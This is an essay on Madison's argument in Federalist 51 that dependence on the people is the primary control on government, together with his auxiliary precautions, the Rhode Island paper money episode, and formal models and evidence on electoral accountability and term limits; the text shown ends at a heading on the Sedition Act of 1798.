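# Dependence on the people as the main control on government in Madison's Federalist 51, and what is left of it with powerful AI systems

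## What Federalist 51 argues

*The Federalist 51*, by James Madison, is a short essay on how to keep a government from abusing its powers. The New York *Independent Journal* printed it on 6 February 1788, while Americans were deciding whether to adopt the Constitution drafted in Philadelphia the year before. Madison's primary control is the government's dependence on the people. A government depends on the people, in this sense, when those who run it need something the people can withhold, such as an office, a salary or obedience. He calls the other controls "auxiliary precautions", chiefly meaning branches of government that can resist one another and have a motive to do so. The essay is famous for these precautions, but Madison introduces them as supplements to a control he takes to be already in place.

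The new Constitution would replace the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that had joined the thirteen states since March 1781. Under the Articles, according to Ballotpedia's page on *Federalist No. 47*, Congress could not levy taxes and could only ask the states for money, and it defaulted on pensions that it owed to soldiers of the Revolutionary War. Federalists wanted a new national government. Anti-Federalists, among them Patrick Henry and George Clinton, wanted to amend the Articles and thought that the proposed government would endanger individual liberty. They were especially vigorous in New York and Virginia, as Teaching American History's introduction to *Federalist 39* notes, and to answer them Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote eighty-five essays under the shared name Publius. (Hamilton and Madison both claimed No. 51. Its modern editors give it to Madison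 on internal evidence.)

Much of the reasoning in these campaign essays already appears in Madison's *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, a memorandum he wrote in April 1787, before the convention met and he had a constitution to defend. This is some evidence that he believed what he argued in the essays.

### From a definition of tyranny to the structure of government

Madison opens No. 51 by asking "to what expedient then shall we finally resort", after rejecting other answers in the previous four essays.

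In *The Federalist 47* Madison takes up the complaint that the Constitution mixes legislative, executive and judicial powers that ought to be separate. He accepts the principle behind the complaint. He writes that the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person, a few or many hold them, and whether they inherited power, seized it or were elected. By this definition an elected body can be tyrannical, so elections alone cannot prevent tyranny.

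Madison denies that the separation of powers forbids all mixture. Both sides in the debate deferred to Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, who had taken England as his model of a free constitution. In England the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords tried impeachments. Madison concludes that Montesquieu allowed each branch some part in the business of the others, and meant only that whoever holds the whole power of one branch must not also hold the whole power of another. Madison then goes through eleven of the thirteen state constitutions (he skips Rhode Island and Connecticut, whose constitutions predated the Revolution) and finds that none kept the branches wholly apart. Maryland declared that the three powers should be forever separate, but let its legislature choose the governor. In South Carolina the legislature appointed officers down to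 captains in the army and navy.

Some mixture of powers is harmless and some is not, so something has to hold each branch to its share. The state constitutions had mostly relied on a clear statement of the limits. In *The Federalist 48* Madison calls such statements "parchment barriers" and denies that they hold. He thinks the legislature is usually the branch that exceeds its limits. Americans had been watching for a king, which makes sense where a king has large powers. But in a representative republic the executive has narrow powers and a short term. The assembly's powers are wider and harder to mark off, so it can hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure. It alone has access to the people's money. It has a strong influence over the pay of governors and judges, and in some states full control of it. Its members are also bold, because they suppose they have influence over the people.

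That last reason is in tension with the idea that dependence on the people keeps officials in check. On Madison's account, the branch closest to the voters is the dangerous one, partly because of that closeness. Popular backing gives legislators the confidence to take over the work of other branches, and the voters may not mind.

Madison's evidence comes from two states. For Virginia, he quotes a long passage by Thomas Jefferson. The state's constitution required the three branches to stay separate, but it left the governor and the judges dependent on the legislature for their livelihood and, in some cases, for staying in office. When the legislature took over executive or judicial business, nobody was in a position to object. Jefferson wrote that it had decided many questions of right that belonged to the courts, and that its direction of the executive was "becoming habitual and familiar".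 He took no comfort in the fact that voters had chosen these legislators, because 173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one. As a former governor, Jefferson was well informed about the legislature's control of the executive, but he also had a stake in the matter.

For Pennsylvania Madison had something nearer to an audit. The state's constitution provided for a Council of Censors, an elected body that inquired whether the branches had kept within their powers, and it sat in 1783 and 1784. From the facts that it collected Madison reports that the legislature had:

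- passed a great number of laws without first printing the bills for the people to consider, as the constitution required;
- violated trial by jury and assumed powers that the constitution had not given it;
- taken over executive powers;
- varied the judges' salaries, which the constitution fixed, and drawn cases away from the courts.

The printing rule in that list existed so that the people could watch their representatives, and the representatives had ignored it. The executive had often broken the constitution too. Madison excuses this by saying that many of the breaches came from the necessities of war, most of the others followed the legislature's known wishes, and Pennsylvania's executive was a council so large that it behaved like an assembly. The last excuse is rather convenient, since it lets him count the executive's offences as more evidence against assemblies.

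If written limits fail, the people might enforce them. Jefferson had proposed that any two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote of its members, could call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. In *The Federalist 49*, Madison agrees that the people are the only legitimate source of power, that the branches get their authority from them, and that it should be possible to appeal to them on great and extraordinary occasions. But he objects to doing so routinely. A legislature that won over one of the other branches, or even a third of that branch's members, could leave the remaining branch without this remedy. Every appeal would also imply that the government had some defect, and frequent appeals would wear away the reverence that even a good government needs. Madison also worries that appeals would stir up public passions. He thinks Americans wrote their existing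 constitutions calmly because a common danger held them together, and he does not expect that condition to return.

Madison's main objection is that the legislators would win the argument. They are numerous, live among the people and have relatives and friends everywhere, while governors and judges are few and most people never meet one. The legislators would then very likely win seats in the convention, where they would judge their own case. Madison admits that they might lose if the legislature behaved so flagrantly that no one could excuse it, or if the executive were a popular favourite. Even then, he says, the public would judge by passion and not by reason.

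Madison argues in *The Federalist 50* that holding appeals to the people at fixed dates would not help. If the intervals are short, the dispute is still heated. If they are long, an assembly intent on some goal will hardly stop because someone may censure it in ten, fifteen or twenty years, and by then the abuse has either done its damage or become entrenched. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors was supposed to conduct such a review every seven years. Some of its leading members had sat in the legislature or the executive during the years under review (the essay's editors count fourteen former assemblymen), and the council split into two fixed parties that opposed each other on every question, however unrelated. As far as Madison knew, its decisions never changed what the legislature did. In one case the legislature rejected the council's reading of the constitution and prevailed.

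Madison cites the Council of Censors as evidence in No. 48 but presents it as a failure in No. 50. If passion governed the council's decisions, its list of offences is open to doubt. Madison notes in No. 48, however, that both sides on the council accepted most of the facts, and agreement between enemies is decent evidence, better than Jefferson's word alone.

In Nos. 49 and 50, Madison argues that the people would be poor judges of disputes between branches over what the constitution allows. He still leaves the people their power to elect representatives and to refuse them another term.

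Having found outside remedies inadequate, Madison turns in No. 51 to the "interior structure of the government", which he wants to arrange so that the branches keep one another in their places. Each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to choose every legislator, executive and judge through wholly separate channels. Madison allows exceptions, above all for judges, who need special qualifications and hold their places permanently. He applies the same rule to pay, because a president or judge whose salary the legislature could cut at will would be independent in name only.

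Madison says the "great security" against one branch gradually gathering the powers of the others is to give each officeholder the constitutional means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them. The means are powers such as the veto, and the motive is ambition. A president who wants to be powerful will resist a Congress that tries to take his powers, whether or not he cares about liberty. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison grants that the need for such devices may reflect poorly on human nature, but says that government itself is the greatest such reflection, since angels would need none. People who set up a government of men over men must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Dependence on the people is "the primary controul on the government", but experience has taught "the necessity of auxiliary precautions".

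The legislature is strongest in a republic, so the branches cannot have equal powers of self-defence. Madison therefore proposes to divide the legislature and strengthen the executive. He has doubts about an absolute veto, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He thinks some link between the president and the weaker house of the legislature might do better. The Constitution lets two thirds of both houses override a veto and gives the Senate a share in treaties and appointments (National Archives transcription). Madison also sees a "double security" in the division of power between the states and the national government, because the two governments will control each other while each also controls itself.

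### What experience had taught

The experience in question was of elected legislatures, over the roughly eleven years from the first state constitutions of 1776 to the convention of 1787. In Virginia and Pennsylvania, assemblies took over powers that belonged to the other branches. In the *Vices* memorandum, Madison is at least as worried about what assemblies did to citizens. They passed too many laws, filling as many pages in a few years of independence as in the century before, and they repealed laws before anyone could try them out. Many of the laws were also unjust, which alarmed him most because it cast doubt on the principle that the majority is the safest guardian of both the public good and private rights.

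Voters can remove unjust legislators at the next election only if they notice what their representatives have done, and Madison did not think they reliably noticed. People seek office from ambition, from personal interest or for the public good, and experience had shown him that the first two motives were the most common. The self-interested candidates also worked hardest to get elected. Once in office, they could present a selfish measure as a public benefit and win reelection by the same methods that had won them the first election. Honest but uninformed colleagues would follow a persuasive leader.

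Madison thought another cause was "more fatal", which is that voters sometimes know what their representatives are doing and want it done. If a shared interest unites a majority against creditors, say, or a religious sect, only regard for the common good, concern for reputation and religion can restrain it, and he found all three weak. His example was paper money in Rhode Island, where he supposed no ordinary citizen or assemblyman had ever cared how the policy looked in France or Holland, or even in Massachusetts.

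Events in Rhode Island were extreme, but the pressure behind them was common. Seven states issued paper money in 1786, according to *Financial History* (2015), and Madison complained to Jefferson that August about the "folly" of it. Rhode Island's rural politicians were struggling with the state's debt from the Revolution. Their Country Party ran on the slogan "To Relieve the Distressed" and won every branch of the state government in April 1786, according to *Paper Money* (2023), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC). The next month the legislature approved £100,000 in paper, a huge sum for such a small state. The state lent the notes against land, and creditors had to accept them. A debtor could deposit the notes for a creditor to collect, and a creditor who didn't claim them within three months lost the debt for good.

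Merchants and creditors in the port towns resisted, and in June the legislature passed a Forcing Act against anyone who refused the notes at face value. The penalty was £100, with no jury trial or appeal, according to the encyclopedia entry *Trevett v. Weeden (Rhode Island, 1786)*. John Weeden, who sold meat in Newport, accepted only silver or gold. John Trevett sued him for refusing the notes, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Trevett v. Weeden (1786)*. The court dismissed the complaint, and the Assembly summoned the judges to answer for it, as recorded in the title of a 1787 pamphlet by James Varnum, Weeden's lawyer. Accounts differ on what the judges had decided. According to *Early Paper Money of America*, on the Newman Numismatic Portal, they declared the law invalid because it denied a jury trial. According to the encyclopedia entry, they did not strike the act down but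 interpreted it so that it had no effect.

The summons illustrates the danger Madison saw in one branch depending on another. Rhode Island's Assembly had always been stronger than its governor. It elected all civil and military officers and was the last court of appeal, according to CSAC's essay on ratification in Rhode Island. The judges who defied the Assembly in Weeden's case owed their positions to it. The legislature repealed the enforcement rules in December, so resistance had some effect. But the notes stayed legal tender until September 1789, when they were worth a tenth of their face value. The state paid off its large war debt in these depreciated notes.

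Whether the Country Party ruined the creditors on purpose is open to dispute. According to CSAC, the legislative majority intended the currency to lose its value. *Small State Big History*, a site on Rhode Island history, puts much of the blame on merchants for running a false propaganda campaign to destroy confidence in the notes. Paper money did not have to end this way, since New Jersey and Georgia had some success with theirs. Madison's general point holds in either case. Rhode Island's legislators had made a promise, won election on it and begun to keep it within a month. Their dependence on the people worked, but it did not protect the outvoted creditors. A strong second branch would have helped Weeden more than a more responsive Assembly.

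*Separation of Powers*, an introductory essay from the University of Chicago Press, contrasts Madison's view of legislatures with that of the jurist Nathaniel Chipman, who held that legislators need no constitutional tribunal to call them to account. In Chipman's view, they properly answer only to public sentiment. Governors and judges can tell them how a law has worked, but the legislators alone decide how much weight to give that information. His position keeps Madison's primary control, dependence on the people, and drops most of the precautions. The main argument against it is the record of the 1780s.

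### Independent of one another, dependent on the society

In No. 51, Madison wants the branches to depend as little as possible on one another, but he wants all of them to depend on the society. Readers often treat these claims as one. Both appear in one sentence, where he recommends making the two houses of the legislature as little connected as their shared work and "their common dependence on the society" will allow.

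The branches of a government can all depend on the people without being independent of each other, and the reverse is also possible. Under Virginia's first constitution, the voters chose the legislature, which chose the governor and filled the principal offices. Every branch therefore depended on the people, but the governor could not risk displeasing the legislature. In England, the king and the hereditary lords did not owe their positions to the House of Commons and could resist it, but only the Commons had any claim to come from the people. Dividing power among many rulers does little for the people if none of those rulers depends on them. In Venice, a body of hereditary nobles held absolute power over everyone else, and Jefferson cites it when he says that having many despots instead of one is no relief.

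Madison says that the private interest of each official can be a "centinel over the public rights", but he does not spell out why rivalry between officials should benefit anyone except the officials. A natural explanation is that their ambitions depend on the voters. A senator defends the rights of the Senate because a seat in it is worth having, and to keep that seat or rise higher he must stay acceptable to people who must themselves stay acceptable to the voters. The University of Chicago Press essay traces this idea to John Trenchard, an English writer who argued in 1698 that every man will act for his own interest, and that the remedy is to join the representatives' interest to the people's so that representatives who serve themselves also serve the people. On this reading, the precautions benefit the public because officials depend on the people, which is the primary control. Madison's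 text would also support a more modest reading, in which rivalry simply slows down anybody who tries to collect all the powers.

### The republican test and the offices of 1787

The dependence can be quite indirect, judging by the definition in *The Federalist 39*, which Madison had published three weeks earlier. He defines a republic as a government that derives all its powers "directly or indirectly from the great body of the people", and whose officers serve at pleasure, for a limited period or during good behaviour. The power must come from the great body of society and not from a favoured class, or a handful of nobles could call their rule a republic, but the people may appoint the officers indirectly. Madison uses this test to reject Holland, Venice, Poland and England, which were usually listed as republics. He could hardly have demanded direct election, because most American states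 would have failed the test. Eight of the thirteen governors owed their office to a legislature.

The phrase "great body of the people" overstated who had a say under the Constitution. Each state decided who could vote, and the Constitution counted three fifths of a state's enslaved population towards its seats in the House while giving enslaved people no part in filling them. Madison knew this was a difficulty. Republican theory treats right and power as the same thing, both lodged in the majority, and he had written in 1787 that the theory "becomes still more fallacious" where slavery exists.

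The table shows the main offices as the convention designed them, before any amendment.

| Office | Who chooses | Term | Who sets the pay | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | Voters in each state who qualify to vote for the larger house of its legislature | Two years | Congress, by law | Two thirds of the House can expel a member |
| Senate | State legislatures, two senators for each state | Six years, with a third of the seats falling vacant every second year | Congress, by law | Two thirds of the Senate can expel a member |
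| President | Electors, whom each state appoints as its legislature directs; the House, voting by states, if the electors produce no winner | Four years | Congress, which cannot raise or lower it during the term | The House impeaches; two thirds of the senators present must convict |
| Judges | The President nominates and the Senate consents | During good behaviour | Congress, which cannot lower it while the judge serves | The House impeaches; two thirds of the senators present must convict |

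Under the original Constitution, voters directly choose only their representatives, and they can remove no one between elections. They can decline to reelect a representative, but they control the other officials only indirectly, through the people who choose them. A senator is one step further from the voters than a representative. A judge is further still, because voters choose the people who choose the officials who appoint him.

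Congress sets the pay of all three branches, which seems to breach Madison's rule that no branch should depend on another for its income. The convention therefore limited Congress's power over salaries. Congress cannot raise or cut a president's salary during his term, and it cannot cut a sitting judge's. Congress's own money comes from taxes, and bills to raise revenue must begin in the House. The Constitution also forbids funding the army for more than two years at a time, the length of a House term, so a president who wants to keep his soldiers paid has to return to a body that has recently faced the voters.

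All four rows pass the test of Federalist 39, but not equally well. The test covers the source of an officer's power and the tenure on which he holds it, but not whether he still needs anything from the people once he is in office. A representative needs their votes every two years. A judge gets his authority from the people at several removes, and he then keeps his place and salary during good behavior, whatever they think of him. Madison writes in No. 51 that permanent tenure must soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever made the appointment. Yet in the same essay he writes that all authority in the federal republic will be "derived from and dependent on the society", as if authority that comes from the people must also remain dependent on them. Judges' authority plainly does not, and he accepts this as an exception.

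### A will independent of the society

Madison returns to the Rhode Island problem near the end of the essay. A republic must protect society from its rulers, and it must also protect one part of society from injustice by another. He sees only two ways to do the latter. One is to include so many groups that an unjust majority is unlikely to form, which is his argument for a large republic. The other is to create a power independent of the majority, "that is, of the society itself". Hereditary and self-appointed governments use this second method. A king, for example, can protect creditors from a majority of debtors because the debtors cannot vote him out.

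Madison calls a hereditary or self-appointed ruler "at best" a precarious security for a minority against the majority. A power independent of the society may take up the majority's unjust views as easily as the minority's rightful interests, and it may turn against both. These risks exist even if the ruler is not wicked. Some kings have protected the weaker party, but neither the minority nor the majority can dismiss a king who stops, so the minority is safe only as long as he chooses to protect it.

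Madison's memorandum of 1787 contains an earlier and in one way more exact version of this idea. In it, Madison asks for a sovereign neutral enough between interests and factions to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another, and controlled enough that it cannot set up an interest of its own against the whole. An absolute prince is neutral enough, since he has no reason to prefer debtors to creditors, but he often sacrifices the happiness of all his subjects to his ambition or avarice. The voters of a small republic can stop their government from sacrificing the whole society, but that government takes sides within it. Madison treats neutrality and control as separate properties, and suspects that a ruler usually becomes neutral by escaping control.

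Madison can imagine people asking for a power independent of them. If the union broke up into smaller republics, he writes in No. 51, oppressive majorities would form more easily, and the stability and independence of some member of the government, "the only other security", would have to increase in proportion. He predicts that if Rhode Island left the confederacy and governed itself alone, its majorities would oppress its minorities again and again, until the factions themselves, tired of their own misrule, called for some power altogether independent of the people.

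## The House of Representatives and the threat of losing office

Voters directly chose only the House of Representatives, so if dependence on the people can control officials anywhere, it should do so there. Madison discussed the House in *The Federalist 52*, published on 8 February 1788, two days after No. 51, and again eleven days later in *The Federalist 57*. In both essays his argument rests mainly on the fact that representatives must soon face the voters again.

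### Two-year terms

Madison wants the House to have "an immediate dependence on, & an intimate sympathy with the people", and he thinks only frequent elections can secure this. He also wants the House to depend on nobody else. If the state governments could change the franchise as they liked, he argues, the House would depend too much on them. He therefore approves of giving the vote for the House to the people who elect the larger house of each state's legislature, because the state constitutions fix who those voters are.

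Madison doesn't believe anyone can calculate how often elections must be held, so he looks at what had been tried elsewhere. Britain had moved from elections at least every three years to elections every seven. One Irish parliament had lasted the whole reign of George II, about thirty-five years, during which voters could only fill vacant seats. In the American colonies, the time between elections had ranged from one to seven years. Madison reasons that if people kept some liberty under these arrangements, two-year terms can hardly endanger it.

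Madison's examples support the claim that two years is short enough, but they are poor evidence that the frequency of elections matters. Virginia was the first colony to resist Parliament, and as far as Madison knew, it had elected its assembly only every seven years. He says that Virginia's lead was probably accidental and that seven-year terms are still inadmissible. But an assembly whose members could expect to wait years for the next election must have had some other reason to defend its constituents. In this case, the assembly and the voters had a common opponent in London. Madison also says that, as a general rule, the greater a power is, the shorter its duration ought to be. Since the House would hold only part of the legislative power and the state legislatures would be watching it, he thinks it has even less need than Parliament did for terms shorter than two years.

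In No. 57 he answers the charge that representatives would come from the class with least sympathy for ordinary people, and would sacrifice the many to the few. Every constitution, he writes, should aim first to obtain rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then to keep them virtuous while they hold office. He lists five things that should tie a representative to the voters:

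1. The voters have preferred him to others, so he probably has some of the qualities that deserve it.
2. He will feel some gratitude to people who have honoured him.
3. His pride and vanity attach him to a form of government that has raised him up.
4. He must soon face another election, and will sink back to the level he rose from unless he has earned another term.
5. The laws he makes will apply to him and his friends.

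Madison puts the choice of good people first, but he has limited trust in it. He says that all the other securities "would be found very insufficient without the restraint of frequent elections". Gratitude fades as a person gets used to power, so the next election has to come before it is gone. The fifth tie also needs support from the voters. When Madison asks what would stop the House from exempting its own members from a law, he appeals above all to the vigilant spirit of the American people, who would presumably vote such members out.

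Opponents also disliked the size of the districts. Five or six thousand citizens would elect each representative, while about five or six hundred elected a state legislator. Madison replies that a larger electorate is more likely to contain a fit candidate and is harder for rich men to bribe.

### What an official stands to lose

Economists and political scientists later turned the fourth tie into a model. Suppose a representative can gain an amount G by abusing his office, for instance by selling his vote on a bill. Let V be the present value of the future terms he can expect if he behaves, and let p be the probability that the abuse costs him those terms. If he behaves, he keeps V. If he abuses the office, he gets G and keeps V only with probability 1 − p. He therefore refrains if V is at least G + (1 − p)V, which simplifies to

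p × V ≥ G.

Suppose a term in office is worth 10 more to a representative than private life, and he values each term at 0.8 of the one before it. If he could keep winning indefinitely, the value of his future terms, V, would be 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + ... = 40. A bribe of 30 would then deter him only if p, the chance that taking it loses him his seat, is at least 30/40, or 0.75. A bribe of 50 would tempt him even if he were certain to lose his seat. If he can serve only one more term, V drops to 8, and a bribe of 10 is enough.

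The probability p depends on how the voters who decide the election will react. When Rhode Island's legislators forced creditors to take depreciated paper money, p was close to zero because the majority had asked for the measure, and a legislator who refused would have risked his seat.

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, modeled a case in which p is 1. An officeholder can profit by overpaying government contractors, who return some of the money as campaign contributions or promises of a job, so the officeholder wants to spend more public money than anyone else does. The voters all want the same level of spending, and they can observe what he spends. They set a limit and remove him if he exceeds it.

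Even these voters can't stop the abuse completely, because if the limit is too strict, the officeholder does better by taking all he can now and being voted out. Suppose he could take 10 in a term, his salary only matches what he would earn elsewhere, and he again values the next term at 0.8 of the current one. The voters then have to let him take about 2. Taking only 2 means giving up 8 now, which is what the next term is worth to him today.

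Barro's equation supports Madison on the length of terms better than Madison's own examples do. A longer term delays the punishment, so an official discounts it more. On the same assumption about salary, an officeholder who discounts the future at 10 percent a year could keep about 18 percent of the possible takings under two-year terms and about half under Britain's seven-year terms. A higher salary also strengthens voters' control because it gives the officeholder more to lose. Barro points out that if voters cut the salary until the office, even with its illicit income, was no more attractive than private work, they would lose their control altogether.

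Voters seldom see as much as they do in Barro's model. In Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), they see results but not conduct. The official learns how favourable conditions are, then decides how much effort to make. The result is his effort multiplied by the conditions, so voters can't tell a lazy official in a good year from a diligent one in a bad year. The best they can do is set a standard and reelect him if the result meets it. In Ferejohn's simplest example, where conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the official makes an effort only when conditions are in the better half of that range. Otherwise, reaching the standard would take more effort than the office is worth to him, so he does nothing and accepts defeat.

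Voters can set a higher standard the more an official gains by staying in office rather than being out, so an official or party that expects to return to power soon after a defeat has less to fear. Ferejohn concludes that voters have less control when only two parties alternate in office.

Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a mistake in Ferejohn's analysis, in a comment that reuses his title, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Voters can get more effort out of an official early on by making their standard more lenient over time, whereas Ferejohn had thought they should keep the same standard in every term. Presumably the prospect of easier terms later makes the office more worth keeping. Voters who forgive a long-serving member may therefore be more sensible than they seem, at least in this respect.

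Ferejohn's most worrying result is that when voters each want benefits for themselves, an official can stay in office without giving any of them anything. Suppose each voter demands a certain level of benefits in return for his support. The official needs only a majority, so he satisfies the majority that demands least and gives the others nothing. Anyone left out would then do better by demanding a little less, and this undercutting continues until everyone demands nothing. The majority in this model does worse than the one in Rhode Island, which gained at the creditors' expense. Ferejohn's solution is for voters to judge an incumbent by how the whole society has done, though he admits that they may disagree about how to measure this and that candidates will tempt them to vote for their own share.

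In these calculations, V is zero for an official who knows he is serving his last term, so no value of p will deter him. Alexander Hamilton, writing as Publius, raised this problem in 1788 in *The Federalist 72*. He opposed a rule that would bar presidents from reelection, because a greedy man who had to give up the office by a fixed date would take as much as he could beforehand. If he could hope to stay, "his avarice might be a guard upon his avarice." Hamilton added that an ambitious president facing certain exclusion might try to hold on to power unlawfully. The formula leaves out this possibility, since it assumes that an official who loses an election leaves office.

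The last-term problem can also spread backwards. Ferejohn argues that voters who expect an official to behave badly in a final term won't grant him one. The term before it then becomes his last, so he has no reason to behave well in that one either, and so on back to his first term. Barro suggests giving retired officials something else to lose, such as a pension that depends on good conduct or an appointment that their party can withhold. Ferejohn avoids the problem by supposing that the real competitors are parties, which have no last term and can discipline their members.

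### Choosing representatives who need no threat

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon defines accountability in a way close to the threat account. One person is accountable to another if there is an understanding that he should act on the other's behalf, and the other can reward or punish him for how he does it. But voters can also use an election to find someone who would act well without being threatened. Fearon calls this selecting good types, as opposed to sanctioning poor performance, and emphasises that the two can conflict.

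Suppose voters discover that their representative has sold his vote, but they still expect him to serve them better over the next two years than his opponent would. If they vote on that expectation, they will keep him instead of carrying out the threat to remove him. A representative who foresees this has little to fear from being found out. This problem doesn't arise in Ferejohn's model, because all his politicians are alike and voters lose nothing by replacing one with another.

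Voters can often use elections both to choose good officials and to discipline bad ones. If they treat good performance as evidence of a good official, even a bad one has to perform well to be reelected. But this makes bad officials harder to spot. In a study of American governors, summarised in the Inter-American Development Bank's *How Do Elections Affect Policy Outcomes*, bad governors who work hard in their first term look like good ones, so more of them reach a second term, when the threat of losing office no longer restrains them. When the researchers ran their model with every bad governor behaving well in the first term, welfare still rose by 6.8 percent. In that model, the gain from stronger threats outweighed the harm from poorer selection. The result also implies that many bad governors currently don't behave well in their first term.

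Selection has a larger role in recent theory. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model voters who keep or replace a series of politicians, some of whom always make an effort while the rest are opportunists. They find that good conduct in the long run is always possible. Where incentives are strong, opportunists may make a sustained effort, but some equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour by voters and politicians) still include long-run shirking. Where incentives are weaker, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and selection matters more than discipline. The mimicking effect suggests why weak incentives might be less harmful than they sound, since an opportunist who isn't afraid of losing office soon reveals himself and voters can replace him.

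Madison's order in No. 57, first good rulers and then precautions, is consistent with both accounts, but they have different implications for dependence. An official who behaves well only because he wants another term needs something that the people can withhold, while one chosen for his honesty may need nothing from them once he has the job. The advantage of the honest official is that he will behave in his last term as he did in his first, but if voters have misjudged him, they have no control over him until the term ends.

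### Governors and mayors who cannot run again

Term limits make it possible to test whether elections work by threat or by selection, because they create officials who can't run again. According to a primer from the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, they apply to the president and the governors of 36 states, but not to members of Congress. If elections work only by threat, officials should do worse in their last permitted term, whereas if they work only by selection, the limit shouldn't change how a given official behaves.

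Timothy Besley and Anne Case found that between 1950 and 1986, American states taxed and spent more per person under governors whom the law barred from running again. We would expect this if governors like to spend more than voters want and the threat of losing office restrains them. But when Besley and Case extended the data to the mid-1990s, the difference gradually disappeared. They suspected that they had left something out of the analysis.

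Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, thought the missing factor was the number of terms the law allowed. In the early postwar years most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Over the following decades nearly a third of the states moved from one term to two, and now only Virginia keeps the one-term limit. A governor in a second and final term, like one limited to a single term, cannot run for reelection, but voters have already reelected him once. Besley and Case treated both kinds of limit as the same, and so mixed governors whom voters had screened with governors whom they had not.

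Alt and colleagues use a small model to show how the different limits separate threat from selection. Suppose that half of all new governors are competent, and that only competent ones can produce a good result. They always do so if they make an effort, and do so 60 percent of the time if they don't. A governor who cannot run again makes no effort. One who can run again has an even chance of finding the effort worthwhile, so a competent governor in that position succeeds 80 percent of the time. Voters reelect only governors who have produced a good result. With these invented numbers, and leaving out the model's allowance for governors who lose their touch, the chances of a good result are:

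| Governor | Can run again? | Chance of being competent | Chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, one-term limit | No | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| First term, two-term limit | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Second term, two-term limit | No | 1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 |

First-term governors are equally likely to be competent under either limit, so the difference between 0.30 and 0.40 comes entirely from the threat of defeat. The difference between 0.30 and 0.60 comes from selection, since neither of those governors can run again.

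Alt and colleagues compared governors using data from the American states over about half a century, controlling for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and each state's own trend. Among governors in the same term of office, those who could run again had higher economic growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs than those who could not. Among governors with the same prospects of reelection, those in a second term did better on the same measures than those in a first. The two effects were similar in size. This would explain why the difference Besley and Case found faded. As states switched to two-term limits, more of the governors serving a last term had already been tested by voters.

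The evidence that the threat of losing office improves government is fairly good, but some of the outcomes measured are ambiguous. Not everyone thinks lower taxes mean better government, though faster growth and lower borrowing costs are easier to read as good performance. Selection also doesn't fully explain the second-term advantage, because governors in a second term have had more practice. And a competent governor may still be dishonest, so voters who select for competence don't necessarily get the virtue Madison hoped for.

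A study of Brazilian mayors by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that, on average, mayors who could run for reelection engaged in less corruption than mayors in their last permitted term. The last-term mayors had already won reelection once, so they should have been the less corrupt group if voters were good at removing corrupt mayors. They were more corrupt, which suggests that for corruption, at least in Brazil, the threat of losing office mattered more than voters' ability to remove corrupt mayors.

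Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini studied Italian mayors whose pay differed for reasons largely unrelated to their quality, and found that better-paid mayors performed better. Most of the improvement came from selection, meaning that more competent people took the job. Less of it came from the effect Barro's argument predicts, that higher pay gives mayors more to lose if they are voted out.

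Members of the House have no term limit, so researchers study how members act without the threat of losing office by looking at those who chose to retire. Some studies found that retiring members of Congress vote less often but don't noticeably change how they vote, while others found that they vote more according to their own views in their last term. A member who votes the same way with no election ahead may agree with his constituents, in which case they chose well, or he may want a job for which he still needs his party's goodwill. Because retirement is voluntary, members who leave may also differ from those who stay in ways that a legal term limit would rule out.

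### Voters who punish the wrong things

The threat account and the selection account both assume that voters can tell good performance from bad. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters don't do this reliably. They call voters' judgments of incumbents blind, and argue that droughts, floods and even shark attacks have affected elections. If voters punish an official for a drought he could not have prevented, his chance of keeping office depends partly on luck, and good conduct does less to improve it.

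The formula gives a rough idea of how much damage this might do. Suppose an honest representative loses 30 percent of his elections because of events he cannot control, and one who abuses the office loses 60 percent. Abuse still doubles the chance of defeat, but p is only the difference between the two figures, 0.3. V also falls, from 40 to about 18, because even an honest representative can no longer count on a long career. The largest bribe the threat can deter is therefore about 5.5. If honesty guaranteed reelection, the same p of 0.3 would deter bribes of up to 12.

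Achen and Bartels's second complaint is that voters forget. Most researchers think that voters judge an incumbent mainly on recent events, and some defend this as a sensible way to remove poor performers. Achen objects that administrations can often do very little about the results voters judge them on. Douglas Hibbs, the main dissenter on voters' memories, estimates that voters give each quarter of a year 95 percent as much weight as the one after it. The first quarter of a four-year term would then carry almost half the weight of the last. If Hibbs is wrong and voters remember only about a year, Madison's short terms become more important. A representative could misbehave for one year of his term and expect voters to forget it, while a senator could do so for five.

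Ferejohn's model is a partial defence of the voters. They can't observe what an official does, and if they excused every bad result that might be due to bad luck, officials would blame luck every time. Voters who hold to a standard will sometimes dismiss an official in a year when nobody could have done well, but they may still be better off than if they had accepted his excuses. This partly justifies voters who punish a government after a flood, since the government could have prepared for the flood or organised relief, but it is much harder to defend voters who punish a president for a shark attack.

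The term-limit studies are a better reply, because they measure officials' conduct and don't assume that voters are wise. Governors and mayors who can run again act differently from those who can't, so they evidently believe that voters will notice some of what they do. They might be mistaken, but politicians have strong reasons to learn what loses elections. The studies can't establish that p is high enough to deter an official who stands to gain a lot, or that voters notice the abuses that matter most.

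What voters notice also depends on what they can find out, which incumbents partly control. A representative can lower p by hiding what he does, as Pennsylvania's assemblymen did by leaving bills unprinted, or by making it dangerous for others to report it.

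## The Sedition Act of 1798, when the branches agreed and an election decided

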